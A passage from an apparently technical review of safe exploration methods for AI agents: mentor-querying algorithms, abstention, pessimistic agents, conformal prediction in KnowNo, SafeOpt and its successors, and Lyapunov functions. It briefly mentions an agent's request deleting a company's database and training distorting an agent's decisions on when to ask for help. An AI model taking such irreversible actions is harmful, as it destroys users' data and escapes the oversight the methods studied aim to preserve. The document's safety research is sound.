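The third reduction keeps the same algorithm and splits the lost reward into losses from acting worse than the mentor would in the same states and losses from ending up in worse states. Since the agent never sees payoffs, its safety guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The researchers can therefore choose one that treats drifting into worse states as the catastrophe. The total risk of drifting is then at most 0.005, and the agent can lose at most 1 point a step by drifting, so it loses at most about 0.5% of the $T$ points available. As $T$ grows, the total risk shrinks, and the average loss per step goes to zero.

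As far as Plaut and colleagues know, this is the first such guarantee for environments with irreversible actions and infinitely many states. They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. One reason is the number of questions the agent asks, which grows roughly in proportion to $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of numbers that describe a situation. With $n = 1$, and ignoring constants, the agent asks on 1% of steps once $T$ reaches 100 million. With $n = 10$, reaching 1% takes $10^{44}$ steps. The agent needs answers from across the whole space of situations, and that space grows exponentially with $n$. Recorded decisions by the mentor would help, and most companies have something like that in their logs.

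### Declining to act

Sometimes nobody is available to answer, and a company that runs thousands of agents may not want to hire thousands of supervisors. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) gives the agent another option, which is to do nothing.

At each step, the agent sees a situation and either abstains or commits. Abstaining earns 0. Committing means following a policy the agent already has, which earns at most 1 point but can lose any amount. The agent knows that the policy does well in one thoroughly familiar situation, and that the policy's average reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance from there. It observes the reward only when it commits, so it learns nothing by abstaining.

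Liaw and Plaut prove that some caution is necessary. If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always commits on its first step can have infinite expected regret. Standard algorithms for this kind of problem do roughly that, because they start by trying every action at least once.

But caution has limits too. Suppose the agent will face 1,000 situations, all 1,000 units away from the familiar one, and $L$ is 1. If the policy would earn 1 point every time, an agent that always abstains misses 1,000 points. If the policy would lose 999 points every time, a single attempt loses about as many points as always abstaining misses in the first case. The agent can't tell which case it is in without trying, and no algorithm does well in both.

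Learning is possible between these extremes. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar situation, with a radius equal to the natural logarithm of $T$, and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cubes and tracks the average reward in each. It commits in a cube until that average, plus a margin of error, falls below zero, and then abstains there permanently. If situations are independent draws from any fixed distribution, average regret per step goes to zero.

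So the agent still experiments, and inside the trusted region it assumes risky actions will turn out well when it is unsure. With a million steps the radius is about 14, so if $L$ is 1, a mistake can lose roughly 14 points. Liaw and Plaut call such mistakes bad but not catastrophic. For the office agent, the trusted region would have to be somewhere mistakes can be undone, such as folders with working backups. The model also contains no permanent traps, since an agent with a long enough horizon can make up for any single loss. Liaw and Plaut also assume that doing nothing is harmless, which isn't true for an agent halfway through moving a database.

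### Assuming the worst

The methods so far rely on a measure of similarity, whereas the agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) relies on its beliefs about the world. It has a list of possible models of its environment, one of which must be correct, and it updates their probabilities as it gains experience. At each step, it selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold $\beta$, say 95%. It then follows the policy that does best in the worst case across those models.

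An agent this pessimistic would rarely try anything, so it also has a mentor. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. The mentor chooses the action if that estimate exceeds the agent's pessimistic estimate of how well it would do itself by at least a random margin, or if every option has a worst case of zero.

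Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent probably never causes anything unprecedented. Take any event $E$ that hasn't happened yet and that a computer can recognize within set limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause it is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)} .$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the probability the agent initially gives to the true model of the world. The constant $c_E$ is the probability it initially gives to a doomsday version of that model, relative to $w(\mu)$.

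Suppose $E$ is the deletion of the customer database. The doomsday version is identical to the real world until the deletion, after which the reward is zero forever. While the database exists, no observation can distinguish the two, so the doomsday version never becomes less probable relative to the true one. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent always includes the doomsday version among the models it considers, and the worst-case future reward for deleting the database is then zero. So the agent either does something else or hands over to the mentor.

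This approach is attractive because nobody has to tell the agent that deletion is bad, or even think of deletion. But the agent has to be extremely pessimistic. If $w(\mu)$ is 0.1 and $c_E$ is 0.01, keeping the risk below 1% requires a $\beta$ of 99.999%. The theorem also applies to good and bad novelties alike, so the agent leaves even harmless things to the mentor if they have never happened before.

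Even so, the agent can do better than its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads pays twice as much, and the agent learns to favour heads. In any environment on its list, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands control to the mentor goes to zero. However, the agent is computationally tractable only when its list of models is very simple, and Cohen and Hutter offer it as an ideal for others to approximate.

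### Learning to recognize a dead end

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents PAINT, a less ambitious method that runs on ordinary computers. PAINT trains a robot to avoid states it can't get out of by penalizing actions that lead to them. The robot works alone until a classifier, a program that sorts states into recoverable and unrecoverable, puts the chance that its present state is recoverable below 50%. The robot then calls a person, who resets the scene and labels the states it has visited since the last reset, which improves the classifier.

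Labelling every state would be tedious, but the person can skip nearly all of them. Every state after a dead end is also a dead end, so the record switches from recoverable to dead end at most once. The person can find the switch by checking the middle of the record, then the middle of whichever half contains it, and so on. A record of 100,000 steps takes about 17 checks. After an accident, an office could find when its data became unrecoverable in the same way, by asking whether staff could still have restored it at noon, then at three.

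In simulation, PAINT needed 80 resets to learn to move a mug around a table and 124 to learn to insert a peg, or roughly one reset for every 25,000 steps. In a maze, about 3,260 labels covered 200,000 states.

The method's main weakness is that the robot learns about dead ends largely by entering them. Xie and colleagues call these states irreversible because the robot can't leave them, but a person can still reverse them, for example by picking up the mug. When neither the agent nor its operator can undo the damage, entering such a state even once is unacceptable. The method is therefore better suited to training a detector in a sandbox, before the agent can affect anything important.

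### Asking when the instruction is unclear

A robot may also need help because it doesn't know what someone wants. In the best-known example from *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The paper's method, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction to determine when the robot should ask. This statistical technique turns unreliable confidence scores into a guarantee.

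A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. These probabilities may be badly wrong, so the researchers calibrate them on 400 example scenarios with known right answers. For each scenario, they record a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. A high score means the model put most of its probability on wrong answers.

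Suppose the researchers want the robot to succeed at least 85% of the time. In the basic version of the method, they sort the 400 scores and take the 341st from the bottom. If that score is 0.93, the robot keeps every option that the model gives a probability of at least 0.07. When only one option remains, the robot carries it out. When several remain, it asks the person to choose, as it would if the model gave the plastic bowl 0.6 and the metal one 0.3.

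The options kept have at least an 85% chance of including the right one, however poor the model's probabilities are. With a worse model, the robot asks for help more often. In a kitchen test with this target, it asked in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and would have asked in 86% with GPT-3.5. Ren and colleagues also extend the guarantee to tasks with several steps, by scoring each example on the correct step in which the model is least confident.

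In a sorting task on a real robot arm, the target success rate was 75%. The robot succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% for a version that never asked for help, but it asked at least once in 92% of trials. Having the language model state whether it was certain was simpler and sometimes worked well, but it didn't let the user set the error rate. The models tested are now very old, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well current agents judge when to ask.

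The guarantee has two serious gaps for an agent that could do permanent damage. It allows a fixed share of failures regardless of how bad they are, so putting the metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as putting a block in the wrong place. It also assumes that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the examples. An agent that keeps learning changes its own probabilities, and often the situations it gets into, so the developer has to recalibrate it. Labelling 400 examples took Ren and colleagues 1.5 to 4 hours, and Cursor's live training can produce a new version of Composer every five hours. Each version may propose different options that someone has to label.

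### Human approval as a limited resource

These methods treat the mentor as a reliable source of good answers. KnowNo's guarantee holds only if the person answers faithfully. Plaut and colleagues allow for a mentor who makes mistakes, but they guarantee only that the agent will be nearly as safe as the mentor. If the mentor's choices carry a risk of 1 in 100,000 per step, the mentor's chance of getting through a million steps safely is about 0.00005, so matching the mentor would not make the agent safe. Plaut and colleagues argue that if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for an application, it may be better to avoid that application.

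People also overrule good advice, as Grigorev did when Claude suggested keeping his new website separate from the course platform.

It also matters whether the agent asks its supervisor to choose an action or to approve one. In the mentor models, the mentor chooses the action, but a person who supervises an office agent is more likely to see a command the agent has already written, with a button to approve it. Approving is harder than it looks, because, as Cohen and Hutter point out, a mentor may fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never have taken those actions alone. For example, an administrator might well approve a 40-line script that empties the wrong table, despite never being willing to write one. The theorems about the mentor models therefore don't apply when the mentor only approves actions.

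A tired mentor may answer the 200th request of the day differently from the first, but Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor has a fixed policy that depends only on the situation. Cohen and Hutter's theory lets the mentor's behaviour depend on everything that has happened so far, including earlier requests. If the mentor tires, though, their agent learns only to do at least as well as the tired mentor.

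If reviewers pay less attention as requests increase, an agent that asks for help more often can be less safe. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent makes 1,000 tool calls a day, of which 5 are dangerous. If it asks about the 50 most suspicious calls, including 4 of the dangerous ones, and a fresh reviewer catches 90% of the dangerous calls they see, an average of 1.4 dangerous calls a day get through. If it asks about all 1,000 and a tired reviewer catches half of the dangerous ones, 2.5 get through. Developers should therefore measure how many dangerous requests reviewers catch as well as how often the agent asks. Approval rates alone reveal very little, because a reviewer who approved all 1,000 calls without looking would be right 99.5% of the time.

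A careless approval can also do harm long after it is given. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm stores the mentor's answers and stops asking about similar situations, even when the stored answer is wrong. An office agent would have the same problem if it saved each approval as a standing permission.

The decision to ask also needs protection. In the methods above, a fixed rule triggers each request. A language model agent often decides for itself when to ask, and training can distort that decision, as it did with Composer's clarifying questions. Penalizing every question could instead make an agent ask too rarely.

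The mentor algorithms ask for help in the hardest cases, which are situations unlike any seen before, provided they can detect them. Plaut and colleagues assume a perfect measure of the distance between situations, which they compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Nobody has such a detector. In their example, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray look nearly identical, but if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 millimetres, a sensible measure would have to place them far apart. It is an open question whether anyone can build such a measure for tool calls.

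Even a perfect detector only prompts the agent to ask for help. If the administrator has never seen the "compact" command either, their answer will also be a guess. They would do better to test the command on a copy of the database.

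## Safe Bayesian optimization

Testing on a copy doesn't work if the copy can't reproduce what matters. Suppose the office agent is allowed to adjust how many gigabytes of memory the company's database server sets aside for recently used data. Too little makes the server keep rereading its disks, and too much leaves other programs short of memory. Either way the server slows down, and if it gets slow enough, it permanently loses customers' orders. A copy of the database has no customers, so the agent has to look for the best setting on the live server.

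Safe Bayesian optimization can be used for numeric settings such as memory, where a result at 2 gigabytes is good evidence about 2.1. A result for one command, by contrast, may be weak evidence about another. The method starts from settings already known to be safe, measures how well they work, and moves to new settings only as far away as the measurements justify.

Ordinary Bayesian optimization looks for the highest value of an unknown function in as few trials as possible. After each trial, it updates a statistical model of the function and uses the model to choose the next setting to try. One popular version, GP-UCB, picks the setting whose result could plausibly be highest. Like R-max, it tends to pick settings whose results are uncertain, including dangerous ones.

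### Gaussian processes

Let $x$ be the memory setting and $f(x)$ the server's spare capacity in thousands of orders per hour. A setting is safe if $f(x) \ge 0$. The agent doesn't know $f$, and each trial gives it only a noisy measurement of $f(x)$ because traffic varies from hour to hour.

The usual model for such a function is a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole functions. Under this model, the function's values at any finite list of settings follow a joint normal distribution, the bell curve extended to several quantities at once. The kernel $k(x,x')$ is the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$. It determines how much a surprising result at one setting should change expectations about the other. A common choice is

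$$k(x,x') = \kappa^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2l^2}\right).$$

Here $\kappa$ is the typical size of the function's values, and the length scale $l$ determines how quickly the correlation fades with distance. A function with a short length scale can change abruptly.

After $t$ trials, the model's best estimate at $x$ is the mean $\mu_t(x)$, and its uncertainty is the standard deviation $\sigma_t(x)$:

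$$\mu_t(x) = \mathbf{k}_t(x)^\top(\mathbf{K}_t+\lambda \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y}_t,$$

$$\sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_t(x)^\top(\mathbf{K}_t+\lambda \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t(x).$$

The vector $\mathbf{y}_t$ lists the measurements, and $\mathbf{k}_t(x)$ lists the covariances between $x$ and each setting already tried. The matrix $\mathbf{K}_t$ contains the covariances among the tried settings, $\lambda$ is the variance of the noise, and $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. The formulas assume that the model's mean was zero before any data came in.

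Suppose $\kappa = 1$, $l = 1.5$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, and the agent's only measurement is a spare capacity of 1.21 at 2 gigabytes. The estimate at 2 gigabytes is $1.21/1.01 \approx 1.20$, with an uncertainty of 0.10. At 3 gigabytes, where the correlation with the measured setting is 0.80, the estimate is 0.96 and the uncertainty is 0.60. At 4 gigabytes, the estimate is 0.49 and the uncertainty is 0.91, close to its value of 1 before the measurement.

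The lower confidence bound is $\ell_t(x) = \mu_t(x) - \beta_t\sigma_t(x)$ and the upper bound is $u_t(x) = \mu_t(x) + \beta_t\sigma_t(x)$, where $\mu_t(x)$ is the estimate and $\sigma_t(x)$ is its uncertainty. With $\beta_t = 2$, the bounds at 2 gigabytes are 1.0 and 1.4. The method's safety depends almost entirely on choosing $\beta_t$ well.

### How SafeOpt chooses the next trial

Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause introduced the best-known safe method, SafeOpt, in 2015. It uses a Gaussian process and a Lipschitz bound $L$, which limits how fast the function can change: $|f(x)-f(x')| \le L|x-x'|$ for any two settings. This is closely related to the local generalization that Plaut and colleagues assume. SafeOpt also needs an initial safe set $S_0$, which can be a single setting. It then repeats five steps.

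1. It updates the lower and upper bounds for every setting. If an old bound was tighter than the new one, it keeps the old one, so the safe set never shrinks.
2. It extends the safe set. A new setting $x'$ joins $S_t$ if some setting $x$ that was already in the set satisfies $\ell_t(x) - L|x-x'| \ge 0$.
3. It lists the likely maximizers, which are the safe settings that could still turn out to be the best. A setting qualifies if its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set.
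4. It lists the likely expanders, which are the safe settings that could help certify others. A setting $x$ qualifies if $u_t(x) - L|x-x'| \ge 0$ for some $x'$ outside the safe set, meaning that a result as good as its upper bound would certify $x'$.
5. Among all the maximizers and expanders, it tries the setting with the widest gap between its bounds, and adds the result to the model.

In the server example, the agent starts from 2 gigabytes, where the lower bound on spare capacity is 1.0. If $L$ is 0.5, spare capacity can fall by at most 0.5 per gigabyte, so reaching zero takes a change of at least 2 gigabytes. SafeOpt therefore certifies every setting from 0 to 4 gigabytes. The Gaussian process alone would not certify 4 gigabytes, since its lower bound there is about −1.3.

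The upper bound at 4 gigabytes is about 2.3, which makes that setting both a likely maximizer and a likely expander. The gap between the bounds is widest at the two ends of the safe set, so SafeOpt tries 0 or 4 next. If it tries 4 and the lower bound there rises to 0.8, it can certify settings up to 5.6 gigabytes as safe.

Now suppose that $L$ is wrong and that spare capacity can really change by 1.0 per gigabyte. If the true value at 2 gigabytes is 1.0, the value at 4 could be $1.0 - 2 \times 1.0 = -1.0$, and the server would lose 1,000 orders an hour at a setting that SafeOpt had certified. The rule for choosing trials makes this worse because it gives priority to uncertain settings, which tend to be at the edge of the safe set, where an error in $L$ does the most damage. In this example, SafeOpt could try an unsafe setting on its next trial.

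### The guarantee and the price of honest bounds

If its assumptions hold, SafeOpt has two guarantees. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every trial in the run is safe. After a finite number of trials, the setting it recommends is within a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best one it could safely reach from the start. The first guarantee suits cases where harm is permanent, because the chance of any unsafe trial is at most $\delta$ however long the run is. The second can take a long time to achieve, since halving $\varepsilon$ at least quadruples the number of trials the theorem requires.

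An agent that tries only settings it can safely reach may miss the best one. If settings from 0 to 4 and from 9 to 12 are safe but those in between are not, an agent that starts at 2 will not find the best setting if it is between 9 and 12.

For the guarantee to hold, the true function has to stay within the bounds at every setting and after every trial, all at once. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give the formula that most analyses of SafeOpt and its relatives use:

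$$\beta_t = B + R\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_{t-1}+1+\ln(1/\delta)\right)}.$$

$R$ limits how large the noise tends to be, and $\gamma_{t-1}$ is the most information that $t-1$ trials could provide about the function. The troublesome quantity is $B$, an upper limit on the function's norm. The norm measures how large and irregular the function is relative to the chosen kernel. For example, with the kernel used for the server, a single smooth hill of height 3 with the same shape as the kernel has a norm of 3.

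By the formula, $\beta_t$ is always at least $B$. If the function's norm could be as high as 10, the bounds must lie at least 10 standard deviations from the estimate. In the server example, raising $\beta_t$ from 2 to 10 reduces the lower bound at 2 gigabytes from 1.0 to 0.2. SafeOpt can then certify only the settings from 1.6 to 2.4 gigabytes, so using a valid bound can nearly stop exploration.

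### Tuning a quadrotor

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, used the method to tune a quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors. The original SafeOpt uses one function to measure both performance and safety. Their version, SafeOpt-MC, allows any number of separate safety measures and certifies a setting only if it passes all of them.

The first experiment tuned two numbers that determine how strongly the drone corrects errors in its position and speed. In each trial, the drone had five seconds to move one metre. The researchers deliberately included values in the search range that would certainly make it crash. Starting from a poor but stable pair of values, the algorithm ran 30 trials without going below the safety limit and found a pair that gave a fast, smooth response.

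In the second experiment, which used a different controller, the researchers again defined safety in terms of performance, measured by the drone's average distance from its target. Aggressive manoeuvres reduced this error, so the algorithm tried increasingly aggressive settings. These also amplified the noise in the drone's measurements, and it had a serious crash. The method had been limiting the wrong quantity. When the researchers added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on how fast the drone could rotate, the algorithm stopped expanding the safe set before it violated the limit.

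They then had the drone fly in a circle with a radius of one metre, at one metre per second. To increase the speed, they treated it as a "context", a condition that affects the results but that the algorithm doesn't control. The Gaussian process modelled how results at one speed relate to results at another, so the algorithm didn't have to start again at each new speed. The drone safely reached 1.8 metres per second, where the best settings were gentler than at low speed. The theory for this version assumes that the algorithm has at least one setting known to be safe for every context that arises. If it doesn't have one, it can stop and request help from an expert.

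These are impressive results for a real machine, but the theorem doesn't cover the version of the algorithm used in flight. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the Lipschitz bound because it is hard to choose, and certified a setting whenever the Gaussian process's lower bound was high enough. This change is safe as long as the bounds are valid, though in the server example with $\beta_t = 2$ it would shrink the certified range from 0–4 to roughly 1.2–2.8.

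But they also fixed the multiplier at 2, which they note roughly amounts to limiting the risk of each trial separately. Under a normal distribution, the true value falls below such a lower bound about 2.3% of the time. If 30 trials were all at the edge of safety and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one violation would be about 50%. Real trials are mostly further from the edge and their errors are correlated, so the actual risk was probably much lower, but it's unknown by how much.

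### Expanding first, crossing gaps and getting back

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang et al., 2018) introduces StageOpt, which splits SafeOpt's combined search into two stages. StageOpt first expands the safe set until little more seems reachable, then looks for the best setting inside it. This is convenient when safety and performance have different units, because the algorithm never has to compare uncertainty about one with uncertainty about the other. In simulations, StageOpt expanded the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner.

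Sui and colleagues also used it to choose patterns of electrical stimulation for the spinal cord of a patient with paralysed arms and legs. The aim was to improve the patient's grip without causing pain or setting back the rehabilitation. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, the algorithm never chose an unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 steps, and after about 400 its choices were clearly better than the physicians' best choice. However, the experiment involved only one patient, and the method assumes that the patient's response doesn't change over time, which is doubtful during rehabilitation.

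StageOpt still can't cross a gap between two safe regions. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) crosses such gaps by monitoring each trial as it runs. It first explores like SafeOpt, then learns which physical states its known safe controllers can still rescue the robot from. Finally, it tries controllers it has not certified as safe, falling back on a safe one it has already learned as soon as the robot nears the edge of those states.

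GoSafe was tested on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a rotating arm has to keep upright. After 20 trials of ordinary SafeOpt and 100 trials to learn where rescue was possible, GoSafe searched more widely, cutting most of these later trials short. It eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller, and the pole never fell. Another method, which only discourages unsafe trials, found a similar controller in 28 trials in one run and 18 in another, with 10 and 7 failures respectively. Whether GoSafe's extra trials are worthwhile depends on how much harm a failure would do.

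GoSafe works only if danger builds slowly enough for something to intervene. A pendulum takes a moment to fall, and a server may slow down before it loses orders, but the request that deleted PocketOS's database left no time to intervene.

SafeOpt and StageOpt also assume that one trial doesn't affect what is possible in the next. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) drops this assumption. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, is for an agent that moves from state to state, where a state can be safe in itself but impossible to leave. Before the agent visits a new state, the state must have a high enough lower bound, and the agent must also be confident that it can get there through safe states and get back by the same route or another safe one.

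This is essentially Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the agent be able to return home, combined with a model that learns which states are safe. As Sui and colleagues point out, SafeOpt's algorithm is simpler and its guarantee stronger because it leaves out such transitions. They matter for the office agent, however, because converting the customer database to a new format might cause no problems and still be impossible to reverse.

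### Shortcuts that void the guarantee

As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the formula for $\beta_t$ with a rule of thumb. SafeMDP's creators fixed the multiplier at 2, as in the quadrotor experiments, and GoSafe's creators fixed it at 3. Fiedler and colleagues point out that this voids the guarantee, and that practitioners can't find a better value by trial and error, because the guarantee is supposed to hold from the first trial.

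To test how much this matters, the researchers then generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and, for each one, 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements. With a multiplier of 2, the true function fell outside the bounds somewhere in 27% of cases on average, though the rate varied greatly between functions. The test may have been harsh because, according to the paper's description, the measurements covered only a quarter of the range that the researchers checked.

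Straying outside the bounds doesn't always lead to an unsafe trial, so Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt itself. On the worst of the 100 functions, 2,862 of 10,000 runs included at least one violation, and the average across all the functions was about 4%. Even 4% is a lot for a method meant to avoid violations, especially as each run had only 20 trials. When they used a valid formula for $\beta_t$ and gave it the function's true norm, none of 10,000 runs on the worst function included a violation.

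In practice, nobody knows the norm. When the researchers set the algorithm's upper limit on the norm to 2.5 instead of 10, violations returned in 1,338 of 10,000 runs on that function. A very high limit doesn't work well either, because the algorithm may then be unable to certify anything new. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found no way to get a usable limit from what an engineer would usually know about a machine. For example, an administrator might be able to say how much one more gigabyte could slow the server down, but probably couldn't estimate the norm of its capacity function in a Hilbert space.

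### Relying on the Lipschitz bound alone

Fiedler and colleagues' solution is to stop using the Gaussian process to decide what is safe. Their algorithm, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization), needs a Lipschitz bound $L$ and a limit $E$ on the size of the noise. If a trial at $x$ gives the measurement $y$, LoSBO certifies every setting $x'$ for which

$$y - E - L|x-x'| \ge 0.$$

The true value at $x$ is at least $y-E$, and it can fall by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If both limits are correct, every certified setting is therefore certain to be safe, rather than safe with high probability. In the server example, with a measurement of 1.21 and noise of at most 0.21, LoSBO certifies 0 to 4 gigabytes, the same range as SafeOpt.

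The Gaussian process still helps choose which certified setting to try next. If its bounds are too narrow, the search may be inefficient, but it can't become unsafe. Engineers can now adjust the multiplier freely, even during a run.

The table gives Fiedler and colleagues' results from 10,000 runs on each of 100 functions. The last column shows the algorithm's average progress from the safety threshold towards the best possible value.

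| Method | Runs with a violation, on average | On the worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, multiplier fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
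| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

LoSBO beat even the version of SafeOpt that was given the true norm, and it almost never got stuck. But there is no proof that it will find the best reachable setting. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it explores badly on some odd functions, though they found none in their experiments.

The zeros in the last row follow from the proof, because the researchers gave LoSBO a correct Lipschitz bound. They calculated it from the test function and added 10%. An engineer with an unknown function can't do that, and can't safely estimate $L$ from trials either, since those trials would have to be safe before anyone knew $L$. If $L$ is set to 0.5 and the true rate is 1.0, LoSBO certifies the same dangerous setting as SafeOpt. LoSBO's advantage is that an engineer can understand and argue about its remaining assumptions.

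Noise can make a safe setting look unsafe. Suppose noise can be as large as 0.2 and the true value at some setting is 0.1. The setting is safe, but a measurement of −0.1 would look like a violation and might trigger an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues suggest avoiding such false alarms by doubling the noise limit $E$, which makes the algorithm more cautious.

SafeOpt and LoSBO also become impractical as the number of settings grows, because they work through a list of every combination they might try. With 20 possible values for each setting, three settings give 8,000 combinations and six give 64 million. Fiedler and colleagues propose LoS-GP-UCB, a version of LoSBO that needs no list. Each trial establishes that a ball of settings around it is safe, and the algorithm searches inside each ball for the most promising next trial. This keeps LoSBO's safety guarantee and makes the computation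 manageable, but it doesn't reduce the number of trials needed to explore a space with many dimensions.

### Allowing a set rate of violations

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) presents SAFE-BOCP, an algorithm that makes no assumptions about the norm, the kernel or the Lipschitz bound. Without these assumptions, it guarantees only that the share of unsafe trials won't exceed a chosen rate $\alpha$.

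KnowNo's conformal prediction sets its threshold from a fixed batch of examples. The online kind adjusts as results come in. SAFE-BOCP keeps a running score $\Delta_t$ of how far it has exceeded its allowance, and after each trial it updates the score:

$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta\,(\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha').$$

$\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 otherwise. $\eta$ determines how strongly the algorithm reacts, and $\alpha'$ is $\alpha$ adjusted slightly to allow for the starting point and a late violation. The multiplier $\beta_t$ grows with the score and becomes infinite when the score reaches 1. The algorithm then goes back to the settings in $S_0$, which were known to be safe from the start.

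For example, suppose there are 50 trials with an allowed rate of 30%, $\eta = 2$ and a starting score of zero. Then $\alpha'$ is about 0.276. If the first trial is unsafe, the score rises to 1.45, so the next trial has to use one of the initial safe settings. That brings the score down to 0.90, which gives a multiplier of about 1.6. After another safe trial the multiplier is about 0.4, and after a third it is zero, so the algorithm relies on its best estimate alone. The algorithm continues to take more risk after safe trials and less after unsafe ones. For any function, at most 15 of the 50 trials can be unsafe.

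Zhang and colleagues compared SAFE-BOCP with SafeOpt on a simulated problem where both used a model in which the function varied about three times more slowly than it actually did. SafeOpt, which is designed to avoid all violations, had a violation rate above 30% for a substantial part of the run, while SAFE-BOCP stayed below 30% throughout. SAFE-BOCP had also reached 97.5% of the best possible value by trial 20, whereas SafeOpt levelled off at 94.5%.

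They also ran both algorithms on film ratings, counting a recommendation as unsafe if the user rated the film below 4 out of 5. SafeOpt needs a bound on the norm of the function that describes a user's taste. Nobody knows that norm, so the researchers had to guess the bound, and SafeOpt missed its target of no unsafe recommendations. SAFE-BOCP kept the rate of unsafe recommendations within each limit they chose.

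Noisy measurements can hide whether a trial was unsafe, so the algorithm counts any result below a certain margin as a violation. With normally distributed noise, it needs a margin of about 2.6 standard deviations to have a 90% chance of keeping to its target violation rate over 25 trials. In a simulated chemical reaction, where the algorithms adjusted the temperature and acidity, this version met its target at every noise level tested. SafeOpt did so only when the noise was large, because noise widens its bounds and makes it more cautious.

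The guarantee requires only a few assumptions. The initial settings must be safe and stay safe, because the algorithm returns to them after a violation. The algorithm also needs prompt feedback when a trial is unsafe. This is feasible for film recommendations, since a user can report disliking a film at once, but harder for backups, since a broken one may go unnoticed for months.

Most importantly, the guarantee, like KnowNo's, limits how often violations happen but not how bad they are. A company might accept a few slow hours on its server to find a better memory setting, but it can't allow even one violation that destroys the only copy of its customer records.

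## Lyapunov and barrier functions

SafeOpt evaluates each setting by the result of a separate trial. An agent that controls something in motion must also avoid states that look safe but from which it can no longer prevent an accident. For example, a car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall is undamaged but can't stop in time. Control theory, the branch of engineering that keeps machines such as aircraft and robots steady, has two tools for recognizing such states. A Lyapunov function shows that an agent can get back to safety, and a barrier function shows that it can always stay in the safe set.

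### Getting back to safety

A Lyapunov function gives each state a number that measures its distance from a safe goal state, such as a pole standing upright. If every step reduces the number, the agent is returning to that goal state.

More precisely, let $f(x,u)$ be the state that follows when the agent applies the control $u$ in state $x$, let $\pi$ be its policy, and call the goal state 0. A smooth function $V$ has to meet two conditions:

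- $V(0) = 0$, and $V(x) > 0$ for every other state.
- $V(f(x,\pi(x))) < V(x)$ for every state other than 0 where $V(x) \le c$.

If $f$ is also continuous enough, an agent that starts where $V \le c$ stays there forever and gets ever closer to the goal. A policy's region of attraction is the set of states from which it always returns to the goal in this way. The theorem is useful because it replaces a question about the whole future with a check on a single step.

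Suppose $x$ is the number of degrees by which a pole leans from upright. Left alone, the lean grows by 20% per step, and a motor can change it by at most 1 degree per step:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t, \qquad |u_t| \le 1.$$

Let $V(x) = x^2$. When the pole leans a long way, the motor's best action is to push back by a full degree, which leaves a lean of $1.2|x| - 1$. This is smaller than $|x|$, and so reduces $V$, only if $|x| < 5$. From 4 degrees, the motor brings the pole upright in nine steps. At exactly 5 degrees, it can only hold the pole where it is. From 5.1 degrees, the lean grows slowly at first, to 5.12 and then to 5.14, but no policy can prevent a fall.

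A policy that makes only small corrections has a smaller region of attraction. If its corrections never exceed 0.4 degrees, it can recover only from leans below 2 degrees.

Uncertainty about the model also shrinks the region where $V$ can be proved to fall. If the agent knows only that the lean grows by between 10% and 30% per step, it has to allow for 30%. Then $V$ is certain to fall only if $1.3|x| - 1 < |x|$, so the limit drops from 5 degrees to 3.33. Gusts of wind shrink the region too. If the lean grows by exactly 20% but a gust can move the pole by 0.2 degrees at each step, the limit is 4 degrees, and the pole settles only to within 0.2 degrees of upright.

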